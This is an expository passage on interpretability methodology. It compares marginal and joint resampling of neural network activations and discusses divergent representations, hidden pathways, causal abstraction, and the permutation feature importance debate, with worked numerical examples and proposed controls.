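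Suppose a layer has 100 units, each with mean 0 and variance 1 across inputs, and every pair has a correlation of 0.75. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation across the units on a single input. The units mostly rise and fall together, and subtracting μ removes this shared movement. The average of σ² is then (1 − 0.75) × 99/100, so σ is about 0.5 on almost every input. Marginal resampling draws each unit's activation independently, so the units no longer move together and σ rises to about 1.

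Now suppose the network's answer depends only on the difference between two further units, C and D, which the experimenter does not resample. After normalisation this difference is (C − D)/σ, ignoring the small effect of C and D on σ. Marginal resampling of the other 100 units halves the normalised difference, while joint resampling leaves it about the same. If the answer depends on the size of the difference, halving it increases the error. If the answer depends only on the sign, accuracy stays the same but the network becomes less confident.

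The readout does contain an interaction here, because all 100 units enter σ. But σ hardly varies on ordinary inputs, so the relation among the units carries no information about the answer. The network works normally only if the relation holds, much as it does only if its weights stay fixed. The binding marks that link people to countries are different, because the answer depends on which marks match.

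### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for interventions in general. It calls an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the set that the network produces on ordinary inputs of the intended class. It proves that swapping coordinates between activations will eventually create divergent ones, unless the ordinary set already contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Each value in a missing combination occurs in some ordinary activation, so swaps can assemble the combination one coordinate at a time. For example, if the ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal position of its rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a point outside the disc, r√2 from its centre.

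The theorem covers only whether a combination can occur, not how often it does. Two correlated Gaussian units can take any pair of values, so they satisfy its condition even though marginal resampling makes some pairs hundreds of times more common.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far activations in language models diverge from ordinary ones after three common interventions. They shifted binding marks as Feng and Steinhardt had, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and used distributed alignment search, which learns directions in activation space that correspond to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They measured divergence by earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. After all three interventions, the altered activations were farther from ordinary ones than samples of ordinary activations were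 from each other. They add that this doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong, because some divergence is harmless.

An unnatural combination of activations can be harmless if the next weight matrix maps the change to zero, or if later layers depend only on a unit's sign and the change preserves it. For example, suppose that unit B is 5 when unit A is high and 1 when A is low. Combining a high A with B = 1 produces a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because B is still positive. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

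Pernicious divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In their example, four activations feed three neurons:

n₁ = relu(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = relu(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = relu(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "class A" if the neurons' sum is positive and "class B" otherwise. Class A produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), while class B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron is inactive for all four activation vectors. Adding the average difference between the classes (A minus B) to (0, 0, 1, 0) changes the answer to A, but only because the third neuron becomes active. The experiment therefore seems to confirm an account of how the network recognises class A, although the network normally recognises it differently.

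Marginal resampling can activate the same neuron. If every donor comes from class A and its two activations are equally common, four combinations are equally likely:

| h₁, h₂ | Where the combination occurs | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| 0, 1 | Class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 1, 1 | Nowhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | A |
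| 0, 0 | Class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% because a combination that is ordinary in class B gives the wrong answer. The new combination, which never occurs normally, gives the right answer with the largest sum. With the same draws, the average sum rises from 0.375 to about 0.69, entirely because of the new combination. The change in accuracy therefore reflects ordinary processing, while the change in the average sum is mostly an artefact.

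A divergent activation can also cause a dormant change, which affects behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value to the example. After the intervention, the network still outputs A when this value is below 0.75, but outputs C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, the network never outputs C when the value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would think the intervention had no side effects.

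In another of their examples, the network computes h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ always equals h₂, so these two units together normally contribute nothing to the output. Replacing h₂ alone can nevertheless reverse the output's sign. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely between real neurons. It is more plausible for sparse autoencoder latents, which often largely cancel one another.

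### Training interventions to stay close to ordinary activations

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where an experimenter is learning which directions to swap. For each swap, they average ordinary activations that have the values the altered activation is supposed to have. They then add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for the distance between the altered activation and this average.

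Grant and colleagues found that small penalties reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without reducing the success rate of the swaps. In a small artificial network, training the directions only on a version of the penalty gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 when training them only on the network's answers. Both methods succeeded on more than 99% of swaps, but they differed when directions learned on one group of classes were tested on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in success on the new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

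This remedy doesn't work well for marginal resampling. If two units always match on ordinary inputs, there are no ordinary activations in which they differ, and so none to average. Pulling the altered activation towards the ordinary ones would also restore the match that the experiment is meant to break.

### Recombining parts of hidden states

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how much freedom unusual combinations can give an experimenter. They study causal abstraction, the attempt to show that a network implements a simpler algorithm. The experimenter picks a map that rewrites each layer's activations as new variables, assigns some of these variables to steps of the algorithm, and swaps their values between runs. If the network's answers change as they would in the algorithm, this counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

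Let H be the set of re-described activations that occur before an intervention on a layer. Swapping variables between runs can produce any combination of the parts of its members:

H₁ × H₂ × … × Hₖ × H₀

where H₁ to Hₖ contain the values of the parts assigned to the algorithm, and H₀ those of everything left over. This is the set from which marginal resampling draws if it gives each part its own donor. Some of its members are not in H, and the network reaches them only through an intervention.

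The main proof relies on these extra states. The map must preserve the network's behaviour on H, but the experimenter can choose to send each extra state to an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues conclude that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. This result requires a few further assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations.

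They also found in practice that interventions using a flexible nonlinear map gave the predicted answer 100% of the time on randomly initialised language models, although these models could not do the task, which was to supply a recipient's name. The map failed to generalise when the training and test sentences had no names in common, which suggests that much of its success came from memorisation.

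An experimenter who resamples neurons has no such map to adjust, so the theorem doesn't make marginal resampling meaningless. The theorem matters when someone searches through many units for a large joint-marginal difference. Rotating the axes is enough to create or remove a difference, and nonlinear units give far more freedom to do so. One precaution is to choose the units on one set of inputs and measure the difference on another.

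### The debate over shuffled input features

Researchers who explain models by their input features have argued about the same problem for years. They measure a feature's importance by replacing its value with values from other examples, and they have to decide how those values should relate to the remaining features.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain models by removing features, describes several ways to replace the missing features. It classifies quantitative input influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick proposed in 2016, as drawing these from the product of their marginals, which is marginal resampling applied to inputs. KernelSHAP, a popular attribution method, draws them from their joint marginal distribution, which is joint resampling. Other methods draw them conditionally on the remaining features. The first two approaches are the same when only one feature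 is missing.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to shuffling a feature that depends on other features. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The measured importance of pregnancy then depends on how the model extrapolates to cases absent from its training data.

One simulation used a target generated from ten features, five of which had the same coefficient and should have been equally important. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. Linear models ranked the features correctly. The error therefore required not only shuffling and correlated features, but also a model flexible enough to behave differently away from the data.

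A simpler simulation shows the cause. The target depended only on feature 1, but features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, so the data lay along a diagonal and left two corners of the square nearly empty. Random forests responded almost only to feature 1 near the data, but to both features in the empty corners. Shuffling feature 2 moved many points into those corners, which made feature 2 look important. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks on such data, and predictions varied much more between networks in the empty corners than near the diagonal.

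Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend breaking the dependence. They were arguing against conditional versions of SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, and don't discuss extrapolation. Their point is that an explanation of a model should describe what happens when someone sets one of its inputs, which is different from what one can infer by observing that input. Setting feature 1 to x₁ gives an expected output of

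E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] p(x₂, x₃)

where the sum runs over the values of the other two features. Their distribution doesn't depend on x₁, because the intervention has cut that connection.

They illustrate the problem with preserving the dependence between features using a model that outputs its first bit and ignores its second, on data where the two bits are always equal. If missing features are drawn conditionally, the second bit reveals the first, so it receives half the credit for the prediction. Drawing them from the unconditional distribution correctly gives the second bit no credit. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise argues that conditional averaging introduces causal effects that don't exist.

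This argument supports joint resampling more than marginal resampling. In the formula, features 2 and 3 keep their joint distribution p(x₂, x₃), so setting feature 1 breaks its relation to them but not their relation to each other. Giving features 2 and 3 separate donors is a further intervention that needs its own justification.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) renews the extrapolation objection and proposes ways of shuffling that keep new points close to the data. One method transforms every feature to have a Gaussian distribution, predicts one feature from the others, and shuffles only the errors of that prediction. The paper also proves that, for a perfect model with squared error, free and restricted shuffling estimate different quantities, so their results can differ without either being a faulty estimate.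 In the earlier example of a network that computes A + B from units with a correlation of 0.8, shuffling A freely raises the squared error by 2. Drawing A conditionally on B raises it by 2(1 − 0.8²) = 0.72, because this measures only the information in A that is not in B.

### What carries over to hidden units

Much of the disagreement over input features arises because people want to explain different things. A random forest's predictions do depend on feature 2 in the empty corners, so the shuffled importance is true of the forest, but it is misleading about the data and about what the forest does on ordinary examples. Experiments on hidden units study the readout itself, so the causal defence applies directly. If setting two units to mismatched values changes the output, the readout is sensitive to the combination. Extrapolation is still a problem for the stronger claim that this sensitivity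 contributes to performance on ordinary inputs.

Retraining, one of the alternatives Hooker and Mentch recommend, is less useful here because it would not show what the existing readout does. Refitting a decoder to shuffled brain activity has the same limitation.

Training several networks from different starting points is more informative. Most of the networks should share a response to mismatched units if it comes from fitting the task, whereas an accident of extrapolation should vary between networks, as the predictions of the 100 neural networks did in the empty corners. However, the experimenter has to find corresponding units in each network, and all the networks could extrapolate in the same misleading way because they have the same architecture.

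### Conditional resampling and its cost

Conditional resampling avoids some unnatural combinations by restricting the donors. If all donors share the current input's class, a rise in loss cannot come from mixing classes. Matching donors by token position or text length excludes other irrelevant mismatches. Any remaining rise in loss could come from either a lost relation or a new combination of activations within the matched group.

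Stricter matching leaves less of the relation to test. Take the earlier example in which two units are always equal and take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Suppose the readout outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. Joint resampling always gives 1, while the result of marginal resampling depends on what the donors must share with the current input:

| Donors must share | Dependence removed | Average output, marginal resampling | Gap from joint resampling |
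|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Whether the value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3) | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The exact value | 0 bits | 1 | 0 |

The readout is the same in every row. In the last row, the experimenter would find no reliance on equality because the matching rule always keeps the units equal.

The joint-marginal difference also disappears whenever the replacement values must fit together as they do on ordinary inputs. Suppose the experimenter draws A from one donor and then draws B only from inputs with that value of A. The pair has probability p(a)p(b | a) = p(a, b), which is its ordinary joint distribution. The procedure is now joint resampling, so the difference is zero for every possible readout. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for data with a suitable Gaussian structure, their shuffled points follow the same distribution as the original data. Their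 shuffling then avoids extrapolation, but it also preserves the relation that marginal resampling is supposed to break.

But matching the donors on a relation doesn't always preserve it. In the line-break example, an experimenter might take the character count from a text with 45 characters in a line of 50, and the line width from a text with 75 characters in a line of 80. Both texts have five characters left in the line, but combining the count of 45 with the width of 80 leaves 35. The test stops working only if the imported values have to satisfy the relation together.

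### Matching scale or covariance

An experimenter can test whether a change of scale explains the result by holding σ at its value from the joint run while giving the units separate donors. In the normalisation example, the output then returns to normal, which shows that the difference between the joint and marginal results came from σ. If the loss stayed high, scale could not be the whole explanation, but other kinds of novelty could still explain the result.

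Shrinking the resampled activations until σ is back at 0.5 has a similar effect on the output. But it also reduces each unit's variance from 1 to about 0.25. This changes the units' marginal distributions, which could itself raise the loss.

A more thorough control is to match covariances by giving each principal component its own donor. This also keeps the average of σ², which depends only on means and covariances. But it reduces the gap in expected output to zero for any quadratic readout, so an experimenter using it could not detect a readout that multiplies two correlated units. It doesn't ensure natural activations either, since GPT-2 responded differently to covariance-matched points than to real ones.

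### Resampling a growing share of units

Breaking every relation at once may push a network far outside its normal range, so it helps to break a few at a time. Start with joint resampling, and give each unit its own donor with probability s. Two units keep a shared donor with probability (1 − s)². If the readout contains only pairwise interactions, as a quadratic one does, the gap in expected output is

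gap(s) = [1 − (1 − s)²] × gap(1)

This predicts 19% of the full gap when s is 0.1 and 75% when s is 0.5. The prediction would not fit if the gap stayed near zero until most units had separate donors and then rose sharply. That curve could mean that the network fails only when the activations are very unusual, but a readout that depends on many units at once could also produce it.

A gap that appears at small values of s is better evidence, because most of the set still comes from one input. But it doesn't rule out novelty, because a single mismatched pair may be enough to activate a hidden pathway, as the combination (1, 1) did in the three-neuron network.

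### Dependences the readout should ignore

A placebo test breaks a dependence that the readout shouldn't use if the hypothesis is right. If this does as much damage as breaking the relation of interest, the network is probably just sensitive to unusual activations. The test is especially clear when only the sign of B matters. Replacing B with a value of the same sign from another input breaks the dependence between the sizes of A and B, but should leave the output unchanged. Replacing it with a value of the opposite sign should change the output.

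To make the placebo a fair comparison, an experimenter should check that both interventions remove a similar amount of total correlation and move the activations a similar distance from ordinary ones. Even then, the network may be more fragile in some directions than in others, so it is better to use several placebos.

Grant and colleagues suggest another way to check for harmful divergence. They find the ordinary activations nearest to an altered one, fit a flat surface to them and project the altered activation onto it. They then add the leftover part to other ordinary activations and see whether the outputs change. This can detect a general disturbance to the network but cannot distinguish it from the loss of a relation. Suppose two units are always equal, so that ordinary activations lie on the line a = b. If the altered activation is (1, 0), its projection is (0.5, 0.5) and the leftover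 part is (0.5, −0.5), which is the mismatch between the units. A readout that compares the units will respond to this mismatch, so the divergence will count as harmful even though the response shows what the experimenter wanted to know, that the network uses the relation.

### Networks trained on a known relation

An experimenter can also try the method on a network that has to use a particular relation. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on a suitable task, though they didn't use marginal resampling. Each input contains four vectors, x₁ to x₄, and the network must decide whether the statements "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" have the same truth value. The networks were more than 99% accurate, which they could not have achieved by using x₁ and x₂ separately, since neither vector alone determines whether the two are equal.

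Suppose half of the pairs are equal, and an experimenter replaces x₁ and x₂ in a network that always answers correctly. Vectors from separate donors are almost never equal, so the accuracies would be:

| Donors for x₁ and x₂ | Current x₁ and x₂ equal | Current x₁ and x₂ unequal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random donor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate random donors | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| One donor, matched on whether its x₁ and x₂ are equal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
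| Separate donors, matched in the same way | 0% | 100% | 50% |

With random donors, the average accuracy hides the network's reliance on the relation, as in the earlier example of the three sports. Separating the two kinds of input or matching the donors reveals this reliance. A trial like this can therefore expose a flaw in the design before anyone uses the design on a network whose mechanism is unknown.

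The experimenter should also train a second network on the same inputs, but with a task that needs x₁ and x₂ only separately. If joint and marginal resampling give different average outputs in that network, the difference is a false positive, and its size gives some idea of how much damage unusual combinations do by themselves. Success on both networks shows that the method can work, but a large language model may respond to unusual activations in ways that a small network does not.

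The equality task also avoids most of the novelty problem, because unequal pairs are common in its training data. Marginal resampling turns an equal pair into an unequal one, which the network has learned to handle, so its wrong answers come from the changed relation. Experimenters can look for the same advantage in larger models by choosing relations that vary between inputs and checking whether the mismatched activations resemble those that occur when the relation actually differs.
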